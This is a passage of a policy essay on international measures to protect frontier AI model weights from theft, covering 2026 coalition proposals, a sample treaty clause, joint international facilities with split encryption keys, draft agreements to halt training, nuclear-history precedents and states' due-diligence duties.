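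The four texts all address companies or other organisations that develop AI, trade in it or run data centres. None obliges a government to protect the weights it holds itself, so a treaty would have to add that duty, particularly if it is meant to cover military models or stolen copies.

### The coalition proposals of 2026

Several authors proposed common rules for frontier AI in 2026, mostly in response to a dispute in Washington. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic shut the models down for everyone, and public access to one of them, Fable 5, returned 18 days later. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the lack of any standard process for judging a model's security risks.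 He recommends that Congress create a review agency, with a path towards mutual recognition among allies. Such an agency could certify how laboratories guard their weights, although the June dispute was about misuse of the models through Anthropic's service.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, laboratories would fund the body and Washington would back it. It would test models for cyber, biological and deception risks. Testing would be voluntary at first and might later become a condition of entering the American market. Hassabis would apply the rules to models from any country, but he does not explain how an American body would compel Chinese developers to submit theirs. TechCentral contrasts the plan with the view of Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, that security comes from broad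 access rather than technological barriers. A developer who holds that view has little reason to join a coalition that aims to keep weights secret.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in June for a federal agency with the power to block unsafe models. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published in September, he set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. None of these is a weight security standard, but an evaluator who works inside a laboratory every day would be well placed to notice if an engineer left a copy of the weights on an unprotected machine.

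The voluntary pact that the White House and leading AI companies announced that month covers internal controls, a team to run them, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. A company could include weight security in its internal controls, but none of the four commitments specifies how secure the weights must be.

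Other plans depend on access to markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an essay in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil make access to their combined markets conditional on safety tests and independent audits. Weight security could become another condition, which a company would have to meet to sell in those markets, wherever it kept its servers. An earlier plan in Lawfare, "Chips for Peace", would have the United States and its democratic allies regulate frontier AI at home and share the benefits of safe systems, especially with states that would otherwise miss out.

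Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit. If they are right about development in general, security should be among the easier things to audit, provided that the auditors can keep their findings secret. Other industries have long experience with security audits.

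Most of these plans focus on what a model can do and leave its storage to the developer. This may be a mistake even for the plans' own aims. Under both the Hassabis plan and an American executive order of June 2026, developers would give officials or testers access to models up to 30 days before release. The weights stay where they are if testers use the model over a connection to the company, but if testers receive a copy, it could also be stolen from the testing body, which would hold the unreleased models of every major laboratory at once.

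### A sample clause

The parties could combine a duty to stop named attackers with regular revision and real tests. One possible wording is:

> Each Party shall ensure that anyone who holds the weights of a covered model on its territory, including the Party itself, protects them well enough that an attacker of the class listed in the Annex would probably fail to copy them. The Parties shall review the Annex every six months and within 30 days of any reported leak. They shall publish the Annex but keep the controls at each site confidential. Once a year, a team independent of the holder shall attack each site using the means available to the listed class of attacker. If the team succeeds, the Party shall forbid the holder from training further covered models until the holder has repaired the fault.

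A "covered model" would be one above the treaty's compute threshold. The Annex might list RAND's third class of attacker, OC3, for most covered models and its fourth, OC4, for the most capable. Because the security obligation includes the word "probably", a single theft would not prove that a party had breached the treaty.

A security standard goes out of date as attackers improve. The clause partly corrects for this because RAND defines each class of attacker by its resources. As hacking tools improve, the same budget buys a stronger attack, so the duty becomes stricter without the amendments that a list of required controls would need.

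Fist and colleagues write that AI's abilities in cybersecurity double every five months. At that rate, those abilities would grow about 28-fold between reviews two years apart, and just over twofold between reviews six months apart. The danger to a laboratory might grow more slowly, since defenders can use the same tools. Even so, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from an American advocacy group, warns that frontier development may outrun any fixed review cycle. ARI would have developers report on how far they have automated their own research every quarter, and within four business days of any material change. The clause requires a review after a leak for the same reason.

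If the Annex is revised often, a company might finish a building to a standard that no longer applies, because it can change its software in six months but can't rebuild a data centre in that time. The Annex would therefore need longer deadlines for walls and wiring than for software. Governments would also need to agree in advance that changes to the Annex take effect without new ratification. Scholefield and colleagues discuss a model for this, the framework convention, in which states first accept broad duties and fill in the details later through protocols.

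Publishing a standard may also help attackers, so the clause would make the class of attacker public and keep the controls secret. This follows a practice in American export controls described in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). For decades, officials have published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies know their obligations, but have kept the methods of assessment classified.

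Some information would still get out. A thief who reads that a site is only required to stop OC3 attackers learns that an operation with OC4's resources has a good chance of succeeding there. But a serious attacker would assume anyway that the site uses most of the measures RAND has published. The secrecy probably hinders the other parties more than the thief, because they can't check whether the controls are any good.

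A laboratory may comply only on paper. It may have a security policy, training records and a certificate while an engineer has forgotten a copy of the weights on a test server. An auditor who reads only the documents will miss that copy. The risk grows if the laboratory can choose its auditor, as the White House pact allows, because it can choose a lenient one. The Cato Institute welcomes the freedom to choose because it avoids government licensing.

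The annual test attack in the clause would find the forgotten copy more often than an audit would. The attacking team could plant a decoy file as large as the real weights and try to get it out, which tests the limits on outgoing data as well as the locks. But the team can't legally threaten an engineer's family, and a six-week exercise can't reproduce a year-long operation, so the team's failure wouldn't show that an attacker without those limits would also fail. No party would pay for a realistic test on the scale of OC5.

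A trial site might show how effective the standard is before anyone has to meet it. The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, recommends that American defence and intelligence agencies agree with CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, on guidelines for protecting weights, and then build a prototype in a government facility. Test attacks could go further there than at a working laboratory, since they would not interrupt a business or put real weights at risk.

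The parties would still have to choose the attackers for the annual test. Norland's intelligence service might be the most skilled team available, but Norland's rivals would not believe its report that it had failed to break in. They would believe their own service, but that service would then know about any weaknesses it found.

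## Holding frontier weights in joint international facilities

Rival governments that can't trust each other's security tests could keep the most capable models in a facility they run together. Each government would have its own staff on site, so it could see how well the weights were guarded without attempting test break-ins at anyone's laboratory. Nobody has built such a facility for AI. Proposals for one cover voting and membership in much more detail than who would hold the weights.

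### What a shared site would improve

In the earlier example of five sites, four have a 1% yearly chance of a leak and one has a 20% chance, so the combined risk is about 23%. If the owners delete every copy except one at a safer site, the risk falls to 1%. Thieves would then concentrate on that site, but even if this made a leak there ten times as likely, the risk would be 10%, less than half the original. But most of the gain comes from closing the bad site. If a shared standard brought the fifth site up to the level of the others, the combined risk of all five would be about 5%, lower than the 10% risk at the single site.

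A shared site would also let governments split the cost of the strongest protection, since they could pay once for the eight independent layers that RAND calls for at SL5. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's finding that stopping a determined state from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. A joint facility would have the support of several governments.

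A member that can already use the model has less reason to steal it. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes an essay by Karl Mueller on how to avert attacks on AI projects. One of his three strategies is to reward restraint, for example by sharing technology, so that a rival prefers the status quo to an attack. But a terrorist group or an excluded state would want the weights as much as before, and a member might still want a private copy that it could run without asking the others.

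Holding weights in a joint facility does little to prevent theft if companies keep equally capable models in their own data centres, because the facility then becomes another target for theft. Several of the proposed designs therefore forbid frontier training outside the joint facility.

### The designs

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) make the strictest proposal in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a proposed threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Its computers would have no connection to outside networks. Staff would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and could be imprisoned for disclosing secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral host such as Singapore.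 They would also accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though this would be less secure. *Taking control* (2023), a later account of the same consortium, adds regular tests for vulnerabilities.

A related draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would have one agency both enforce the cap and research highly powerful systems. The inspectors would then belong to the organisation that holds the weights most worth stealing.

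"CERN for AI" plans take their name from the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whose members pool money for machines that none of them could easily afford alone. *Building CERN for AI*, by the European think tank CFG, proposes leaving ultimate control with member countries. These would at first be European states and trusted partners such as Canada, and tiers of membership would protect sensitive technology as the group grew. The plan has to depart from CERN's model here, because CERN's founding convention requires it to make its results generally available, and an AI laboratory that followed the same rule would publish its weights.

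*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) rejects the CERN comparison because frontier AI has far more military value than particle physics and the risk of theft is very high. It prefers a partnership of the United States, its allies and leading companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which a country's tier affects how much technology it receives. The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying Russian air defence missiles, and kept the jets built for it. The remaining members of an AI partnership could not withhold weights that a departing member had already copied.

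The same paper calls a joint American and Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable". Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose one in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*. They would merge a leading laboratory from each country, train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. Each country would get about half of the chips for running the model. They argue that neither side can dominate the other if both have the best model, so they call the flow of ideas between the two countries' researchers "a feature".

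This is the strongest form of the claim that sharing removes the motive for theft, but each country would still wonder whether the other was secretly training a better model. The 2026 talks are far from any such merger. In July, Brookings recommended that they remain a modest exchange of technical practices. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, even the far more ambitious *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, has the two governments only regulate frontier development jointly.

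Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) covers custody in more detail than the other plans. Its proposed structure is based on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Nine founding members (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would hire one or more companies to build AGI. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and half the computing would be on its territory. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and the leaders of all nine would have access to switches that disable the data centres. Intelsat, by contrast, gave its members free access to all inventions and technical data, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

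| Design | Who holds the keys | Who may run the model | May weights leave? | If a member withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Not specified | Vetted researchers; perhaps member states later | The site is isolated; no rule for later deployment | Not specified |
| CERN's own rules, applied to AI | Nobody | Anyone | Yes, by publication | It keeps what everyone has |
| Joint US–China laboratory | Not specified | Both states, each with its own version | Probably, to both countries | Not specified; each would probably keep its version |
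| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, six of whom must agree | The project; countries in good standing buy restricted access | Only by a special majority | Not specified |

The blanks in the last column are a serious gap. If Norland left MAGIC after three years, its engineers would take home everything they had learned. Hausenloy and colleagues would require staff to sign agreements not to work on similar projects, but a Norwegian-style injunction from an international body would have little effect on engineers whose own government had just hired them. A usable treaty would need a long notice period and secrecy duties that continue after a member leaves. If the host itself withdrew, the other members would need the right to remove or destroy the weights before the notice period ended.

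### A key in nine parts

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, an annotated version of the plan, suggests using Shamir's secret sharing, a method published in 1979. The facility would encrypt the weights with a random key of perhaps 256 bits and split the key among the founders. Each share is as long as the secret itself, so splitting a two-terabyte weight file into nine shares would take 18 terabytes, compared with about 300 bytes for the key.

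A straight line is enough to split a key among three states so that any two can recover it. Suppose the key is 7. A computer draws a line that starts at 7 and rises by a secret random amount, say 4, with each step. The line reaches 11 after one step, 15 after two and 19 after three, and each state receives one of these numbers. The state with 11 can't work out the starting point because it doesn't know the slope. If it and the state with 15 share their numbers, they can subtract 11 from 15 to find the slope, 4, and then subtract 4 from 11 to get the key.

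To require six states out of nine, the computer replaces the line with a curve:

f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here k is the key and the other five coefficients are random. The nine states receive f(1) through f(9), one value each. Any six of these points determine the curve and therefore k, which is f(0). Real systems do the arithmetic using remainders after division by a large prime number, so that five shares reveal nothing about the key.

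A burglar who stole the disks, or a host government that seized the building while the model was switched off, would have only unreadable data. Unlocking the weights would take shares from six founders, so the United States would need five others. The five English-speaking founders, which already share intelligence closely, would be one share short. Any four founders could keep the model locked, and if four lost or destroyed their shares, nobody could unlock the weights again.

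Most of this protection ends when the model starts running. Computing directly on encrypted weights is far too slow for a large model, so the machines decrypt the weights once six states have supplied their shares. An administrator who controls those machines can then copy the weights without needing any of the shares. A model with customers runs day and night, so its weights would nearly always be exposed in this way.

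Secure enclaves, which are sealed areas inside a chip, reduce the danger. The founders' computers could release their shares of the key only after a chip had proved which software it was running, and the chip could then decrypt the weights where the administrator can't read them. But the host would have physical access to the chips for years, and researchers with such access have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves. For a running model, joint control of the outgoing cable may matter more than joint control of the key. A member could at least slow copying by posting its own guard at the cable, with a hardware cap on outgoing data.

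Training is harder to protect, because the weights change constantly and the contractor's engineers need access to them. The engineers could copy the weights before anyone encrypts the finished file. Whoever generates the key could also keep a copy, unless the founders use a method in which each contributes randomness and no single machine assembles the whole key.

Split keys help when a member leaves. If Norland withdrew, the remaining states could re-encrypt the file under a new key and issue new shares, making Norland's old share useless. But this wouldn't affect any copy Norland had already made while the model was running. Forethought's switches have the same limit, since they can stop a data centre but can't affect weights that have left it.

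The legal rules for releasing weights also have to match the way the key is split. Forethought's proposal requires two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders for major decisions, including releasing weights. Its draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes and doesn't mention the split key. Under that text, the United States and enough later members could vote to release a model over the objections of most founders, who would then have to choose between obeying the vote and withholding their shares of the key.

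### Lessons from nuclear history

Governments considered joint ownership of a dangerous technology once before. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with uranium mines. The State Department study behind his plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, had concluded that inspectors alone could not police plants under national control.

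The Baruch Plan failed largely over whether controls or disarmament should come first. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The Soviets also rejected Baruch's demand that no state be able to veto punishment for violations. They tested their own bomb in 1949. A country leading in AI would face the same timing problem. It would have to decide whether to move its best weights into a joint site before it could be sure that its rival had no comparable weights elsewhere.

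The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed spreading the authority's plants among many countries, so that a state that seized the plants on its territory would alert everyone else and gain only a fraction of the world's capacity. Spreading copies of a model's weights would not limit the gain in this way, because a state that seizes one copy has the whole model. Spreading data centres among the founders, as Forethought proposes, protects the others from losing all their computing power but gives thieves more places to try. Spreading the shares of an encryption key is closer to the 1946 proposal, because a single share is useless on its own.

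The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) succeeded with a more modest scheme, a bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan that it finished stocking in 2019. The bank holds 90 tonnes, about enough to load one large reactor. A country that meets the agency's conditions can buy fuel there if its normal supply fails, which weakens one argument for building its own enrichment plant. The bank can safely release fuel because a reactor uses it up, and because it would need much more enrichment to make a bomb. Weights aren't used up when a model runs, and they could be misused without much further work. An AI equivalent would therefore have to keep the weights and sell the model's outputs. That might suit countries that can't afford frontier models, but it wouldn't satisfy a government that feared being cut off.

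Urenco is a closer parallel to a joint laboratory. In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to develop uranium enrichment centrifuges together, under a committee of the three governments that decides unanimously. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. Two years later the firm sent him to the enrichment plant at Almelo for about two weeks to help translate German centrifuge designs into Dutch. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers, which helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons. He later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

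Khan's case does not show that a joint laboratory should avoid employing people from many countries, because he wasn't a citizen of any partner state and no partner had sent him. He gained access through a subcontractor with weaker controls than the plant and through a translation job that existed because the partners worked in different languages. Unanimous control by the three partner governments did not limit what he could take home. A colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious and reported him, but the authorities did not stop Khan from leaving.

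This suggests that an AI facility should vet people according to what they can access, regardless of who employs them. A technician who services the cooling system may need as much vetting as a researcher. Khan also took knowledge of how to build centrifuges, which is closer to knowledge of training methods than to a finished model, so even perfect security for the weights would not have stopped someone in his position from taking those methods.

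### A single target, divided loyalties and the host

A facility that held every frontier model would be the world's most attractive target for spies. Keeping a few well-guarded copies is still safer than keeping many copies if some of those would be poorly guarded. The danger of destruction is easier to address, because members can keep encrypted backups in several countries, and a thief who stole one would still need the key. With those backups, a missile strike on the facility could end the service without destroying the models, but a successful theft from it would still expose all of them at once.

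Staff with divided loyalties are a problem for any secret project. Soviet intelligence had several sources inside the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak and which Hausenloy and colleagues cite as proof that a large workforce can keep a secret. Excluding foreigners would have kept out Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who arrived with the British mission, but not Theodore Hall, a young American.

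A mixed staff may even improve security if handling the weights always requires two people from rival states. An American and a Chinese engineer would each have good reason to report the other, while colleagues from allied states might be less watchful. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* ranks a purely national project above an allied one on security, with private companies last, and Forethought accepts that a project with more participants could be harder to secure than an American one. The argument for a joint facility therefore rests mainly on reducing the members' fear of one another, since a government that cared only about leaks would do better to guard the weights itself.

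Distrust of the host is the hardest objection to answer. The host controls the police, the electricity and the road to the airport, and could take over the site within hours. Iran came to distrust France over a similar arrangement. In the 1970s it bought a stake in Eurodif, which enriched uranium at a plant in France, but after the 1979 revolution Iran never received enriched uranium from the company. Iranian officials have cited the episode ever since as a reason to enrich at home.

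A neutral host would reduce the fear of seizure, but it would need enough electricity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that a frontier training cluster in 2030 could draw 5 gigawatts, well over half of the electricity Singapore uses. Singapore could store encrypted weights and serve a limited number of users, but training would probably have to happen in a larger country. Forethought accepts a larger host, putting half the computing in the United States and relying on split keys and remote switches to restrain it. It also doubts that the United States would accept switches in foreign hands, and offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. The other founders could then withdraw their computing power from a host that broke the agreement, but the host could still use its own chips to run any copy of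 the weights it had already taken.

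## Agreements to halt training and the models that already exist

For weight security, the main attraction of an agreement to halt the training of more powerful models is that there would be no new frontier weights for thieves to steal or host governments to seize. Governments would also have fewer models to protect. But developers had already trained dozens of powerful models before anyone drafted such an agreement, and the drafters have concentrated on preventing new ones.

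### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most detailed proposal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published the draft in November 2025. They work on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. They mainly fear that superintelligence would escape human control and kill everyone, and theft of weights is a secondary concern. They would therefore stop progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary.

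The United States and China would lead the coalition, and either could veto its decisions. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and adjust the limits. Members would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither.

The draft also controls chips, because a company could otherwise train in secret. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility declared to the technical body. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips. Article V gives governments 120 days to finish this process, although the timetable in an appendix allows two years for the smallest covered clusters. Scher and colleagues think it is safe to exempt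 sets of 16 H100s, which would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

The ban would cover training runs that use less computation than some models anyone can already download. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a margin for better algorithms, which have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. For the same reason, they would ban research that makes training much more efficient.

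### What the draft requires for weights

Suppose a company in Norland wants to train a translation model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP after the agreement takes effect. The company must report the run to the technical body and let the body's staff examine the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors then visit the data centre to check that the code uses only approved techniques, and either country's inspectors can stop the run from starting.

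Article IV forbids inspectors to take storage devices or data out of the building, but it requires the company to give the technical body checkpoints on request. Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved during training, including the finished model.

The technical body could end up with a copy of every model trained in the monitored range. Article IV requires the body to maintain "robust security practices" but does not specify a security level, a class of attacker to defend against, or a test. The body could avoid much of the risk of holding copies by leaving the weights where they are, because Article XIII allows it to test models on declared clusters as well as at its own premises.

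Two articles conflict over who may see the copies. Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. Read literally, this includes checkpoints, so China could obtain the weights of an American model whenever the technical body requested them. Under Article XIII, however, members get no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. A lawyer could argue that the specific rule about models overrides the general rule about information, but rivals would be unwise to rely on that argument. An explicit exception in Article X would resolve the conflict.

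Some of the draft's other rules might protect weights incidentally. Article VII lets the technical body limit the speed of connections between chips and the data centre's network, so that the chips can serve users but can't train a large model. The same limit might slow a thief copying weights out. MIRI's *Summary* also tasks the technical body with coordinating security standards at monitored facilities. These standards could cover old frontier models, since a developer needs a large cluster to serve many customers. But Article VII itself mentions security mainly in connection with inspectors' access to sensitive sites.

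None of the draft's fifteen articles explicitly obliges a developer to secure older, stronger models. Scher and colleagues recommend better security for AI projects, to keep models from terrorists and rogue states, but only in an appendix of steps governments could take before an agreement. If a criminal gang bribed an engineer to steal a frontier model that Norland's company had trained before the agreement, Norland would not have broken any specific rule about protecting the model.

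The agreement controls chips much more strictly than model weights. Norland would need the technical body's permission to send AI chips to a non-member, but no article requires permission to send that country a copy of Norland's best model. On the first day of the agreement, officials would go to the largest data centres to stop anyone from smuggling chips out. They could search every lorry and still miss a model copied onto a two-terabyte drive in someone's pocket.

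The withdrawal rules have a similar gap. A departing member must give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters, but the withdrawal article doesn't mention weights. Inspectors can count chips and watch their destruction, but a government that deletes a model can't prove that no other copy exists.

### Models older than the agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The total has risen since, but MIRI's 2026 summary includes no newer count, only a 2025 estimate of about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP.

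Earlier arms control treaties required countries to destroy some of their existing weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed the ships that navies had to scrap, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads each. Scher and colleagues cite both as precedents for setting limits below existing levels, but their own proposal would let people keep using existing models that exceed its limits.

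According to the draft, governments can't prevent people from using many existing models because developers have already published the weights. Governments can still prevent large modifications, which require many chips, so the draft bans post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training usually means the later stages of a model's development, but here it includes any further training of a model that predates the agreement.

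This limit is harder to enforce than the main one. An unmonitored set of 16 H100s could reach it in about 73 days, but would need two years to reach the main limit of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues don't specify whether successive runs on the same model count together. If each run counts separately, a developer could improve an old model in many steps, though it would still need approval for each step above 10^22 FLOP. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computation than any of these limits.

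Users can also get better results from an old model without changing its weights. Scher and colleagues recognise that new ways of prompting could greatly improve its performance on important tests. They don't count prompting as training, but would have the technical body watch for such gains and adjust the limits if necessary.

Even if governments can't control published models, they could order the developer of a closed model to protect it, stop running it or delete it. Scher and colleagues instead want people to keep the benefits of existing services such as ChatGPT. Their draft lets the developers of those services decide how well to guard the weights.

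A successful halt would make those weights more valuable to a thief. A stolen frontier model normally loses value as developers train better ones, but under a halt it could remain among the best in the world for decades, so even a theft that took years to plan would be worthwhile. The gap between the best closed and open-weight models would also last, but only until somebody leaked or published the closed weights. The draft has no specific rule against publishing them, and a developer that could no longer sell new models might decide to release its old ones.

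Insider theft might also become more likely. Scher and colleagues expect that some AI researchers could lose their jobs. Some of these researchers would know where their former employers kept model weights. To keep them from joining banned projects, Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 helped keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. Similar support might also make AI researchers less tempted to sell weights.

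The value of old weights depends on whether the ban on research works. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then after about two years a permitted training run of 10^24 FLOP could match a model that had once needed 10^25 FLOP. Stealing the older model would then give a thief less of an advantage, but the halt would be failing.

Negotiators could fill the gap without redesigning the agreement. The draft already requires members to update a register of their large chip clusters every 90 days. Negotiators could add closed models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP to the register, require holders to keep them only at declared sites with a stated level of security, and forbid publication or transfer without permission. The register might help spies identify which companies have frontier models, but they can already work that out from what those companies sell.

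Governments could start work on security before they agree to a halt. Scher and colleagues describe an earlier stage in which the United States and China would send each other confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would cover the systems' capabilities and data centre locations but exclude weights and algorithms. The two governments could also agree on security standards for these systems at that stage.

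### Two other drafts

Miotti's 2023 treaty goes further on existing models by having governments prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above 10^24 FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes. OpenAI would have had to delete GPT-4, which MIRI identifies as the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The gang that stole the Norland company's weights would be breaking the law by holding them, as the company would have been before the theft.

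A ban on possession removes the need for a security standard only if everyone deletes the weights, and governments couldn't check that they had. Anyone who had downloaded DeepSeek-V3 would have an illegal file, and a state that secretly kept a stronger model would have no treaty standard for guarding it. Miotti mentions information security only as an example of the safeguards that governments might require for systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP. As in the MIRI draft, the explicit security provisions mostly concern the weaker models.

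Miotti also expects governments to lower the limit as algorithms improve. Each reduction would make more existing models illegal to hold. A company that expected its model to become illegal next year would have a reason to hide a copy now.

Under his treaty, each member would develop and regularly test emergency plans to stop a dangerous model from spreading, for example by cutting off customers' access to it. Cutting off access works only while the developer controls every copy. A useful drill would also cover theft of the model, because shutting down the service would not stop a thief who has a copy.

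The third draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superintelligence. This draft has the same numerical limits and approach to older models as the MIRI draft, but an international agency with a 15-member council, rather than the two leading powers, would run the system.

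The agency would keep information about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation. This rule avoids the conflict in the MIRI draft over whether the United States and China may receive each other's checkpoints. But the agency could still request checkpoints, its staff would come from the member countries, and the article on training does not prohibit removing storage devices. A treaty could combine this draft's confidentiality rule with the MIRI draft's rule on storage devices.

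| | Scher and colleagues | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Older models above 10^24 FLOP | People may use them, but not train them much further | Same | Nobody may hold, use or transfer them |
| Information about declared runs | Goes to the United States and China | Confidential unless the agency finds a violation | Not specified |
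| Explicit rule on information security | "Robust" practices at the technical body | "Robust" practices at the agency | An example of a safeguard for models from 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP |

### Whether the 2026 models are already too dangerous

Scher and colleagues want to halt training before anyone creates a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. They would also have to do this if a model could automate much of AI research, because it might find ways to build more capable systems with fewer chips.

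Controlling use is harder than controlling training. Fast connections between chips can help inspectors recognise training, but they don't reveal whether a model is helping a student with chemistry or helping someone make a weapon. Inspectors would need to know something about the questions and answers to tell the difference, and many of these are private.

This helps explain why the draft leaves old weights largely alone. If existing models aren't dangerous to run, a leak does limited harm. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, running existing models didn't obviously seem enough to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. That judgement was cautious and didn't cover every danger. The same notes mention that many companies were already monitoring their services for attempts to make biological weapons. Anyone who stole the weights could avoid that monitoring.

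An agreement negotiated now would need a new assessment. Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate that AI's cybersecurity abilities double every five months, which implies an eightfold increase between August 2025 and November 2026. The Commerce Department's licence demand to Anthropic in June 2026 suggests that American officials already saw danger in the use of some models. This evidence does not prove that running a model can cause a catastrophe, but it makes the 2025 judgement a poor basis for leaving the strongest closed models without a security rule.

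If some models have already passed that point, a halt could still prevent worse ones, but it would no longer be enough. Article VII of the MIRI draft requires owners to switch off chips when the technical body can't be confident that nobody is using them for prohibited activities, including banned AI research. If inspectors couldn't tell whether an old model was doing such research, the article could force the data centres running it to shut down. Governments that had promised to keep existing services running would be tempted to accept weaker checks.

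Even a shutdown would not stop a thief from running a stolen model on a small, unmonitored set of chips. Security for the closed models would therefore have to begin before the halt, not after the 120 days governments have to declare their clusters. Securing them would help only if they were more dangerous than the models already available to download. If open-weight models were already as dangerous, governments would have to rely mainly on controlling the chips.

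## The duty of states to prevent leaks from private companies

A shared standard, a joint facility or a halt on training would need a new agreement, but some international lawyers think governments already owe one another a duty that could cover leaks. Under existing law, a state must take reasonable care to prevent private activities on its territory from seriously harming other states, and these activities may include storing a dangerous model carelessly. No international court has applied this duty to AI. The argument relies on analogies, some closer than others, with cases about fumes, sea mines and pulp mills.

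### From smelter fumes to greenhouse gases

In the 1920s and 1930s, a Canadian company's smelter at Trail, British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In their final award (United Nations, *Trail smelter case*, 1941), the arbitrators held that no state may permit a use of its territory that causes serious injury by fumes in another, and that Canada had to make sure the company complied. But Canada had accepted responsibility for the fumes before the arbitration began, so the case does little to establish how carefully a government must supervise a company.

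The International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel case* (1949) is closer to a theft of weights, because the Court never established who caused the harm. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The Court held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, and Albania had warned nobody. The Court said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

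Argentina brought the *Pulp Mills* case after Uruguay allowed private companies to build mills on the river between the two countries. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent significant damage to a neighbour's environment. The state must pass suitable rules and enforce them with some vigilance. The Court found that Uruguay had broken a treaty duty to inform and negotiate with Argentina, although Argentina had not proved that the mill polluted the river. A government can therefore break a duty to inform even if no harm follows.

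The International Law Commission, a body of jurists that drafts international law for the United Nations, turned such decisions into general rules in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The articles cover activities with a high chance of significant harm abroad and those with a low chance of disaster. The second category may include frontier models. The articles aren't binding on their own, and the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* page lists no treaty based on them.

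In July 2025 the Court applied the duty to climate change in an advisory opinion. It held that states must regulate private companies whose emissions contribute to global harm, rejecting some governments' argument that the duty covered only direct harm from one state to another. Like the articles, the opinion isn't binding, but it is the Court's most detailed recent account of due diligence.

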